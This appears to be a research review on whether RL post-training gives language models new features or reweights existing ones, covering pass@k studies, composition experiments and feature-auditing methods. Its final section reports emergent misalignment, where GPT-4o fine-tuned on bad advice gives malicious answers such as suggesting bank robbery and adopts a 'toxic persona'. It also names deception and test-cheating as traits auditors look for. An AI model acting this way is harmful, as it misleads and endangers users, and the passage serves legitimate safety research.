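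Hu and colleagues compared training without a KL penalty to training with one, either subtracted from the reward or added to the training loss. In the 7B model, both versions of the penalty slowed training, and the run without a penalty had the best average score and the greatest growth in answer length. The researchers did not examine the models' features.

If these models mostly reused old features, the KL penalty can't have been the reason. On-policy training and the choice of problems probably contributed. Hu and colleagues estimated how often a language model could solve each problem and removed the ones it never solved. The remaining problems were more likely to be solvable with skills the pretrained model already had.

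A penalty might not always make new features rarer. In the parity example, reusing the old skill of writing out every step moved the output further from the starting model than a new one-step computation would have. A penalty that discourages long solutions might therefore make that skill harder to reuse, and put more pressure on the model to compute things internally. The shorter answers in Hu and colleagues' penalised runs are consistent with reuse becoming harder. The added pressure to compute internally remains speculation, since those models also scored lower, which gives no sign that they had learned to do the missing steps internally.

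## Does RL solve problems that the base model cannot?

Many researchers test what RL adds by counting solved problems instead of looking inside the model. To tell new ability from greater reliability, they use pass@k with a large k. They give the model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, both before and after RL, and compare which problems it solves at least once.

Yue and colleagues (2025) started the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up, and sometimes overtook them, as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes it easier to sample solutions the base model could already produce. This fits the results of Du and colleagues, who checked 29 newly solved problems and found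 that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

In *ProRL* (2025), the first main reply, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve if training runs for long enough. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a broad mix of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model.

### What solved problems can show about features

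A model can solve new problems after RL without gaining a new feature. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right 80 percent of the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so it will probably fail every attempt in a test of a few thousand, and the problem will look unsolvable. If RL raises the success rate per step to 99 percent, the model solves the problem about 60 percent of the time, even though the base model could already do each step most of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the tasks where RL did add solved problems. Counting solved problems does not show whether the steps improved because old features became stronger or because a new feature catches mistakes.

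A model can also gain a feature without solving any new problems. In the parity example, a base model that guesses is right half the time, so it solves nearly every problem within 64 attempts. If RL then creates a parity detector, accuracy on one attempt rises from 50 to 100 percent, but the set of solved problems stays the same. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, tasks built to require a skill that the base model lacks can reduce this ambiguity.

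### More losses than gains

In the revised 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues compared RL models with their starting models question by question, allowing up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics and 2,048 in most other subjects. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. In mathematics alone, it gained 9 and lost 62.

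RL's largest improvements were on questions that both the base model and the RL-trained model could solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, where linked points must have different colours, ProRL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12 to 96 percent, but both models reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts.

ProRL seems to lose problems that its starting model could solve because its answers are less varied. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, it solved 28 percent with one attempt and 30 percent with either two or 1,024. Its starting model rose from 4 percent with one attempt to 40 percent with 1,024. The tuned model apparently kept repeating the same answers, right or wrong. In mathematics, the entropy of ProRL's final answers, which measures their variety, was about half that of its starting model. When the tuned model loses a question, it may therefore have settled on a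 wrong answer without losing any features.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 or 0, the KL-regularised optimum never lowers the chance of success for any number of attempts, so it would not have these losses. Resetting the reference doesn't change this, because each round's optimum would be at least as good as the previous one. The 175 losses must come from training that did not reach the optimum, or from how the researchers sampled. They excluded the least likely words at each step, so a correct solution could still have a small probability under the model but never appear in the test.

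ProRL's "base" was also a fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, rather than a purely pretrained one. It had learned by SFT to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL. Some abilities attributed to the base may therefore have come from DeepSeek-R1's RL training.

However, losses also occurred without distillation. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset with either RL (DAPO) or SFT. On an olympiad benchmark with 256 attempts per question, RL gained 25 questions and lost 61, while SFT gained 49 and lost 25.

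### Agents that search

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found the opposite pattern in a model that can search for information. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions using GRPO with an explicit KL penalty, so their experiment is closer to porby's conditions than most. For each question, the model could search ten paragraphs, only two of which were relevant.

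Some questions required two dependent searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first look up the film and then search for the director's name. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the RL model solved 81. The RL model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. With a single attempt, the base model did slightly better, solving 36.3 percent compared with the RL model's 33.5 percent, and the RL model overtook it only as the number of attempts grew. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

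Six changed questions are weak evidence for this. If RL made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, is then

2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

The table shows this sign test applied to results from both papers. The last three rows come from Zhai and colleagues, and the others from Wu and colleagues.

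| Model or task | Attempts per question | Gained | Lost | Probability of such a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,048 or 8,192 | 48 | 175 | below 0.0001 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,048 or 8,192 | 26 | 86 | below 0.0001 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,048 or 8,192 | 28 | 56 | 0.003 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 1,024 or 4,096 | 8 | 23 | 0.01 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 1,024 or 4,096 | 16 | 23 | 0.34 |
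| OLMo 2 1B | 256 | 83 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Two dependent searches | 64 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Two independent searches | 64 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Mathematics without search | 64 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The evidence that RL shrinks the set of problems a model can solve is strong for ProRL and Skywork, but not for every model. The evidence that RL expands the set is a little stronger than one row suggests. Across both kinds of search question, there were ten gains and two losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.04. Zhai and colleagues also drew separate samples with limits of one, two and three searches, and on the questions with dependent searches, the RL model solved four, four and two more than the base model. But these samples all used the same 100 questions and the same trained model. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved only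 one more question than the base model, and a variant with an exploration bonus, whose training ended early, gained four and lost three. Another full training run might not reproduce the gain.

On the five gained questions, RL seems to have made existing features work together more reliably. In each case, the base model found the first paragraph but misused it, for example by repeating the original question or picking the wrong name. The RL model copied the right name into its second search. Language models can copy a name from a paragraph without RL, and Zhai and colleagues also attribute the gain to reweighting.

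They support this by measuring how well the base model predicts the RL model's successful attempts. It predicted the search queries better than the reasoning, which they interpret as a sign that RL changed how the agent uses information more than what it looks for. But queries mostly repeat names from the question or the last paragraph, so any model would predict them easily. Measuring how well the base model predicts its own attempts would have given a baseline.

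The KL penalty left plenty of room for larger gains. The RL model diverged from the base model by roughly 4 to 15 nats per attempt, and 11 nats is enough to make success certain on a task that the base model solves once in 60,000 attempts.

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, reports a larger improvement in search agents. The researchers trained a much bigger model, GLM 4.5 Air, with a KL-regularised objective, and replaced the reference model with the latest trained model after each round. After three rounds of training on biomedical questions, the model's best score from two attempts exceeded the base model's best from sixteen. They conclude that the trained model solves problems in two attempts that the base model can't solve in sixteen. However, the score is the share of expected facts that a written report contains, so the best score may have risen because reports became more complete, even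 if no question went from unsolved to solved.

They also looked at training questions for another task, in which the agent identifies something from several clues. Of the questions that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, 37.2 percent had at least one success after a round of RL. Some of these would have had a success even without RL. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 44 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row, and then a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 attempts. Sampling the base model a second time would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

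Another of their experiments gives a better idea of what RL taught. When an agent's search history gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. The researchers let one model search and another write the summaries:

| Model that searches | Base model summarises | RL model summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| RL model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Most of the gain came from better summaries. The base model could already summarise, but RL improved its choice of what to keep. That choice might depend on existing features for relevance or on a new one, so it would be useful to compare the two models' activations while the agent writes a summary.

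### Learning from rarely solved problems

Standard RL may lose solutions partly because of how it weights problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes this weighting. If p is the probability of solving a problem, ordinary RL maximises the average of p, while the new method, MaxRL, approximately maximises the average of ln p. The connection with repeated attempts comes from the series

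−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Maximising ln p therefore improves pass@k for every k, while ordinary RL maximises only the first term. In practice, MaxRL divides each answer's advantage by the group's average reward, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. The table shows the resulting weight on a problem. The MaxRL weights are for groups of 16 answers.

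| Chance of solving the problem | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems the model almost always solves and problems it almost never solves. The researchers conjecture that this contributes to the loss of variety. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL improved pass@k over the base model in seven of the eight cases, while GRPO fell behind at large k. Training a model on its own answers therefore doesn't have to shrink the range of problems it can solve.

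MaxRL still needs at least one correct answer to learn from. To get past this limit, Cai and colleagues used a teacher's solutions to a small number of problems. They sampled 256 answers per problem to see which ones the model could solve. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that it rarely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to those 20, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5.

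The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had not solved. The totals imply that the trained models also failed to solve 38 problems that the base models had solved. These counts are approximate because, for one model, the paper lists 86 unsolved problems but its percentages imply 53.

Some of the base models' failures may also come from limits on answer length rather than a lack of ability. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 competition problems in one attempt and only 16.7 percent in 256 attempts. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an older and slightly smaller distilled DeepSeek model averaged 53 percent on the same problems when allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer. The newer model may have run out of tokens before answering, in which case some of the gain from RL could come from learning to finish sooner.

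Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that RL created a feature. SFT on the teacher's solutions could have taught the model the missing step or made it more likely to use a step it already knew. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) likewise used several teacher solutions per problem to make hard problems learnable for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on a set of combinatorics and probability problems rose from 24.7 to 40.7 percent, whereas RL alone lowered it to 20.8 percent.

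### Why the results differ

The number of attempts affects which problems seem newly solvable after RL. On a set of dice questions, ProRL solved every problem within 32 attempts, while its starting model had solved only 54 percent after 2,048. If testing had stopped there, the other 46 percent would have looked solvable only after RL, but the starting model solved them all with 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues classify graph-colouring puzzles with 20 points as a genuine expansion, but the starting model's score on them rose from 76 percent at 2,048 attempts to 90 percent at 4,096, where the test ended.

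A run of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate. With 95 percent confidence, 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17 percent, 64 failures with up to 4.6 percent, and 8,192 failures with up to 0.04 percent. The search studies used 64 and 16 attempts, so the base model might have solved many of their "unsolved" questions with more attempts.

More attempts also mean more lucky guesses, because most checkers test only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If flawed reasoning reaches the right number once in 1,000 attempts, the model gets credit for the problem 23 percent of the time with 256 attempts and more than 99.9 percent of the time with 8,192. Lucky guesses favour the base model, because its wrong answers are more varied.

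Guessing is even easier when a question offers two options. Without searching, Zhai and colleagues' SFT model answered 67 percent of the questions comparing two things when given 64 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed counting an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and by that measure the results look more favourable to RL.

Formatting can exaggerate RL's advantage. The ProRL model had trained on tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, and had learned the format the checker expected. Its starting model might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker accepted only "3 × 11 × 17". Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and cleaned up the answers before comparing the models, which partly explains why their results differ from ProRL's original ones.

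Task type probably matters too. Many mathematics benchmarks leave little room for gains, since some starting models solved over 99 percent of MATH500 with thousands of attempts. In a search task, one poor query can leave the model without information it needs for the rest of the attempt, so small improvements in reliability can have a large effect. This could explain why search agents improve at large k even when RL only reweights existing features. But the search studies also used far fewer attempts, and nobody has tested the same agents with thousands.

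Longer training doesn't consistently help a model solve new problems. Wu and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 300 steps with DAPO. On the olympiad benchmark, the number of questions it solved that the starting model hadn't fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number it no longer solved rose from 22 to 61. ProRL ran for much longer and kept some gains, but it also used a KL penalty, reference resets and a broader mix of tasks, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

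The amount and source of training data may explain why SFT helped in one study and hurt in another. On dependent searches, Zhai and colleagues found that RL solved nine questions that SFT did not, and SFT solved only one that RL did not. They attribute this to the learning method because both methods trained on the same 200 questions. But SFT had one fixed solution per question, while RL generated about 16,000 attempts during training. The SFT model that gained coverage in mathematics had trained on about 103,000 problems.

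### What frontier mathematics can show

By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Computers have checked every step of some of these proofs, which rules out a lucky final answer. It is therefore risky to generalise from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that gains 48 benchmark questions to what the largest systems can learn.

Outsiders can't tell how much of these systems' ability came from RL, because the companies have not released the pretrained models behind them or enough detail about the RL stage to reproduce it. Better pretraining, SFT, RL and more computation at answer time could all have contributed. To isolate RL's part, researchers would have to test the model from just before RL on the same problems, with the same tools and computing budget.

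Even if the model clearly failed before RL, that wouldn't prove that RL created a feature. If a proof takes 500 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in 10²³ attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 61 percent of the time. No feasible number of attempts could distinguish the original model from one that lacks a necessary feature. Researchers would need to compare the model's activations on the steps of the proof before and after RL.

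Because of the same arithmetic, porby's conjecture would be only somewhat reassuring even if it were true. RL could take a model from practically never finding such a proof to finding it most of the time, even if every feature was already present before RL. So a complete list of the reference model's features would not be enough to determine what the model could do after RL.

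## Can RL teach a skill that is known to be missing?

Failed attempts alone can't prove that a pretrained model lacks a skill, so some researchers control what the model learns before RL. They either invent a task that probably appears nowhere in the training data or pretrain a small model from scratch on text they generated themselves. In several of these experiments, RL taught models to combine skills in ways they previously couldn't. But the researchers examined only the models' outputs, so it remains unclear whether the new abilities depend on new features.

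### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as by sorting the letters or removing adjacent duplicates. The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so the model cannot guess what they do. The researchers had the model solve problems with the definitions in the prompt, then deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions. From then on, the model had to remember what each function did when given only its name.

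The RL problems nested two functions, as in func_2(func_16(x)). Training rewarded only the correct final string and had no KL penalty. The tests used a separate set of functions from those composed in RL. The RL model solved 64 percent of tests with two functions, 27 percent with three and about 15 percent with four, although the RL problems never nested more than two. After RL on single functions, accuracy was below 25 percent with two functions and near zero with three or more. Repeated SFT on the model's own correct two-function solutions reached only 15 percent with two functions and at most 2.6 percent with three.

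The starting model did not catch up when given more attempts, although starting models often do on mathematics benchmarks. On five-function problems, the RL model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. RL also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On three-function problems, the starting model usually ignored or misread the nesting. After RL, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was applying a single function wrongly.

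This is good evidence that RL added an ability the starting model lacked, but the original Llama may already have had it. Llama had seen a lot of code, in which nested functions are common. Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 116,000 solutions to problems with one function each. This may have taught it to stop after one function, and RL may have undone that. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle whether it already had the ability.

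The starting model must also have solved two-function problems occasionally, because RL gets no signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. Once a model reliably applies the second function to the result of the first, it can handle three functions by repeating that step.

Composition also transferred to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle with a target number. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills through SFT solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. RL on nested string functions raised this to 35 percent, compared with only 20 percent for RL on single string functions. A model with the same string training but no Countdown training failed completely. RL seems to have taught a general way of working through several steps, which helps only when the model can already do each step.

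### Why some models do not learn to compose

Earlier results looked less favourable. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often produced accuracy above 69 percent on each skill, but the models nearly always failed when a problem required two skills together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the training did not reward combining skills, which fits their own result with single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

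*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result. Its tasks chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL on chains of three to five calculations improved accuracy substantially when SFT had included some chains of two, but not when SFT had covered only individual calculations.

The difference may come from the problems RL started with. Yuan and colleagues started with problems that combined two functions, which their model could sometimes solve. In *Select and Improve*, RL started with problems of at least three parts, and a model that had never chained two calculations may have had almost no successes to learn from. If so, a first round of RL on two-part problems should teach composition without any SFT examples of it.

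Other experiments also indicate that a model must learn the component skills before RL can teach it to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.9 percent on a zero-shot test after SFT on individual skills and then RL on combined ones, compared with 10.5 percent after SFT on combined problems alone. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of the string functions and finds that RL improves performance on new combinations of familiar steps.

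RL's success also depends on how the parts of a solution fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented Countdown solutions as trees of smaller calculations. RL transferred to puzzles with more numbers and to unseen tree shapes, but the models remained weak on right-heavy trees, such as 3 + (5 × (2 + 7)), possibly because a model writing from left to right must commit to the 3 before it has written the rest. It would then have to plan the rest internally, and a missing feature would matter most for that planning.

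### A task with no successes

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for tasks that a model never solved before RL. One was based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape. They invented a small programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot in different directions depending on the colour it reads. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

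Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. With 12,800 failures, its average success rate was probably below 0.02 percent. Ordinary RL made no progress because it had no successes to reward.

The researchers therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. After about 100 steps this reward stopped rising, and fewer than 0.01 percent of programs passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. Each step used 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.01 percent would produce one such program about every 13 steps. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

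Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after long training. The jump might have happened when a new feature became useful, but RL can also produce a steep rise by amplifying a rare strategy, because every success makes the next one more likely.

The model may also have needed fewer new concepts than the invented language suggests. To recognise a sequence, a program must track how much of it has appeared. Such a program resembles a finite-state machine, a standard computer science topic that almost certainly appeared in Qwen's training data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but argue that the game's limited operations require unusual strategies. If they are right, a probe for the correct strategy should fail on the model before RL.

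In their training experiments, they tried replacing partial credit with easier puzzles. An intermediate stage on a different kind of pattern matching led to near-complete mastery, but a stage of similar difficulty on comparing numbers did not. Perhaps pattern matching taught a specific skill that was missing, such as how to track a partial match. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit also failed, and the model never wrote a complete solution.

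The paper's main text gives a learning rate and a group size but no KL coefficient. A strong penalty would have left little net reward for learning the skill. Going from 0.02 percent success to certainty requires a KL divergence of at least 8.5 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty would cancel about 85 percent of a reward of 1.

A second task tested transfer by having the model write programs that simulate bouncing balls. RL training covered six separate complications, such as gravity or a moving box. Afterwards, the model solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two complications, compared with almost none before. Its accuracy fell below 10 percent on the hardest versions of the training problems and stayed near zero on problems with a different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

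### Models with a known history

Researchers who pretrain a model themselves know exactly what data it was trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. In the main experiment, these problems needed 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses did not count.

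After RL, the models solved more problems of familiar lengths on the first attempt, but no more within 128 attempts. RL on longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model sometimes solved, raised the share solved within 128 attempts, both for those problems and for ones with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or much too hard.

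Another experiment tested whether the models could transfer their arithmetic to a new setting. Their pretraining data included long problems about animals in zoos, but only two-operation problems, if any, about teachers in schools. RL then used both settings equally. When school problems made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the longer calculations to the school setting. At 1 percent, RL succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

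Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL needs "seeds" to amplify. That fits the results, although 1 percent of 10 billion tokens would still be 100 million tokens. The failures also don't show that RL can't build the missing part. A model that cannot read the school problems gets no reward, and these runs didn't test whether partial credit would have helped. The main text doesn't give a KL coefficient. (Its β is the share of computing power spent on RL.)

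Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, come closest to teaching a model a missing skill. They pretrained a transformer on an artificial language of 20 symbols with rules for replacing one symbol with several. If the rules include c → ae and a → bc, the model can apply them in reverse to shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During pretraining it saw only single steps. The RL task was to shorten a long string to one symbol, with a reward only for the correct final symbol.

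Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short to write out every single step on harder problems, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the RL model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts became common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about 12,500. The model also reused shortcuts it had found earlier.

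SFT on successful answers produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by how GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. A kind of step becomes more common if

(share of successful answers that contain it) − (share of failed answers that contain it)

is positive. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one of four successes and six of twelve failures. The difference is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so GRPO makes it rarer. SFT sees only the successes and copies the one that contains it.

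In the parity example, RL taught the models to write out every step. The token limit prevents that here, which matters for the question about features. To go from "bae" to "a", the network has to combine two steps without writing the intermediate string. This is probably the best behavioural evidence that RL can make a network do a calculation internally that it previously wrote out.

The feature may still not be new, because a model that predicts chains of steps may already represent what a string will eventually become. Consistent with this, RL reliably produced shortcuts only when pretraining contained enough runs of consecutive shortening steps. Isolated shortening steps at the same overall frequency were not enough. A probe could test whether the pretrained network already predicts that "bae" will become "a" in two steps.

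The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and Boolean circuits, using meaningless names for the logical operations. After SFT taught the model to remove one operation at a time, it solved 39 of 40 problems within the token limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of nine circuits, it also applied a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required: X or (Y xor Y) = X. It had therefore not memorised particular strings. But this identity was probably in Qwen's pretraining data, so RL may have connected the new names to existing knowledge.

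The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | Evidence that the skill was missing | Source of the first reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Almost no success with four functions | Occasional success with two functions | None |
| Sun and colleagues | No success in 128 attempts | Partial credit | Not given in the main text |
| Zhang and colleagues | No longer problems in pretraining | Problems slightly beyond pretraining | Not given in the main text |
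| Abdulsalam and colleagues | No shortcuts in pretraining | Problems that single steps could solve | Apparently included, strength not varied |

The entry for Abdulsalam and colleagues uses the word "apparently" because they list a KL term among the parts of the objective that their analysis leaves out.

### AlphaZero as the limiting case

Reinforcement learning can almost certainly build features under some conditions. As Yuan and colleagues point out, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, started from scratch and went on to beat human experts. It began with random weights and learned from games against itself. In the 2022 paper *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes to its chess network at many points in training. Human concepts such as material advantage and king safety became easier to read from the activations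 as training progressed, although the network had never seen a human game.

AlphaZero starts from a random network, which has few useful chess features to reweight, so training has to build them. RL on a pretrained language model can often just strengthen features the model already has.

AlphaZero also searches many possible continuations before each move, and its network learns to imitate the resulting move choices. The network therefore gets detailed feedback on every position, even in a lost game. It also learns to predict who will win, which rewards it for representing anything that affects the result. By contrast, in RL on checkable answers, a language model may get a single 0 or 1 for thousands of tokens. AlphaZero can also generate millions of games, while developers have a limited supply of good problems with checkable answers.

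Finally, AlphaZero is trained without a penalty for diverging from its random starting network. If a loss scores −1 and a win scores 1, the average score can rise by at most 2, so a penalty with β = 0.1 would limit the divergence to 20 nats per game. Over 40 moves, that is half a nat per move, enough to rule out about 40 percent of a random player's choices. The resulting program would play much worse than AlphaZero, but it would still need some chess features to identify which moves to rule out.

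### A decisive experiment

In the abstract of their September 2026 paper, Du and colleagues mention a synthetic benchmark designed to show whether RL can create new features. The benchmark's features are known by construction, but they report no results from it in the paper.

A decisive version could use a simple task on which the model can earn reward from the start. Each prompt contains 20 random bits, and the model must answer "odd" or "even" in one word. The correct answer is whether the number of ones in positions 3, 8, 12 and 17 is odd or even, but this rule isn't in the prompt. A model that guesses is right half the time, so nearly every group of answers includes successes and failures. The one-word limit prevents the model from writing out its working.

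Researchers would pretrain two small models from scratch. Both would train on the question with random answers, so both would guess. The "taught" model would also train on other text in which the next word depends on the same four bits, which would make the feature useful. The "untaught" model would train on similar text without this dependence. Both models would give the same answers to the question, but only the taught model should have the feature.

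Before RL, linear probes at every layer should find the feature in the taught model and do no better on the untaught model than on a network with random weights. If the probes do better than that, the researchers have failed to create a model that lacks the feature. After RL, the researchers would fit new probes and, as a control, probes for four other positions that never affected the reward. They would also steer along the direction they found, in the trained model and in the untaught model before RL, to see whether the answer switches between "odd" and "even".

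Each model would go through RL with several values of β. By the formula for the optimum, a perfectly trained model would be right 100 percent of the time at β = 0, 99.995 percent at β = 0.1, 73 percent at β = 1, and 52.5 percent at β = 10. Even reaching 52.5 percent requires the feature, because a model without it can't beat 50 percent.

For comparison, SFT would train the untaught model on correct answers. With only two possible answers, grading a guess reveals the correct one, so SFT and RL would have the same information. SFT could also match the effect of each penalty with labels that are right 73 or 52.5 percent of the time.

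| Hypothesis | Untaught model after RL | Comparison that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| RL cannot create the feature | Guesses at every β, and probes find nothing | SFT creates the feature |
| RL can create it, but the KL penalty prevents this | Probes find it at β = 0 but not at β = 0.1 or 1 | The taught model reaches the predicted accuracy at both |
| The penalty limits only how strongly answers depend on it | Probes find it at every β, while accuracy falls from 100 to 52.5 percent | Steering changes the answers less as β rises |

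A failure only at β = 10 would mean little, because the reward would barely affect training. A failure would count against RL only if SFT on the matching labels succeeded. The experiment would also need several random seeds, since a network might learn this feature in some runs but not others.

A harder version could require ten such answers at once, each about a different set of positions. A model that guesses would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average. If RL failed when only fully correct attempts were rewarded but succeeded with partial credit, the obstacle would be the lack of a reward signal.

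If the untaught model gained the feature under a KL penalty, that would show that RL can create distinctions the reference model lacked, contrary to the general form of porby's conjecture. Large pretrained models might still seldom lack a feature that a realistic reward requires. Researchers could investigate that by running the same probes on Yuan and colleagues' Llama model before and after RL, with the KL penalty on in some runs.

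## Do unwanted traits learned in RL rest on features the model already had?

Auditors of language models look for traits developers did not intend, such as deceiving users or cheating on tests. If RL only strengthens, weakens or redirects existing features, an auditor can train an SAE before RL, label the latents that look dangerous, and track them during training. This method may miss some dangerous features if RL can also create new ones.

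The best evidence on this question comes from models that learned a bad trait through SFT. Researchers have looked inside far fewer models that learned one through RL.

### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on about 6,000 questions with either correct or incorrect answers. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on incorrect car advice listed robbing a bank first. The copies trained on correct answers did not show this misalignment.

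To find out why the misbehaviour spread, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of the pretrained GPT-4o. They applied it to the chat model before and after the bad-advice training, using the same 44 prompts, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

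The strongest of the ten is a latent the researchers call "toxic persona". In web text, it responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the mansions they had fired on. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them behave better.

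Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters in pretraining. A villain or a sarcastic adviser would give bad car advice, so strengthening such a character makes the training answers more probable. The model then shows the character's other habits on other topics.

This is good evidence that SFT amplified an old feature, because the latent came from the pretrained model. It is much weaker evidence that SFT created nothing new, because every candidate latent came from the same dictionary. The subtraction test also doesn't rule out another cause. It pushes the activations in one direction at every token, even where the latent is inactive, and a strong enough push towards good behaviour could mask the effect of a new feature.

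A follow-up post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), gives some evidence for this possibility. It examines the latents that had weakened most. One of them is especially active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and adding its direction brought the misalignment score below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. But many of the latents that best reduced misalignment when added did little to misalign the original model when subtracted. Steering can therefore remove a behaviour through a feature that did little to cause it.

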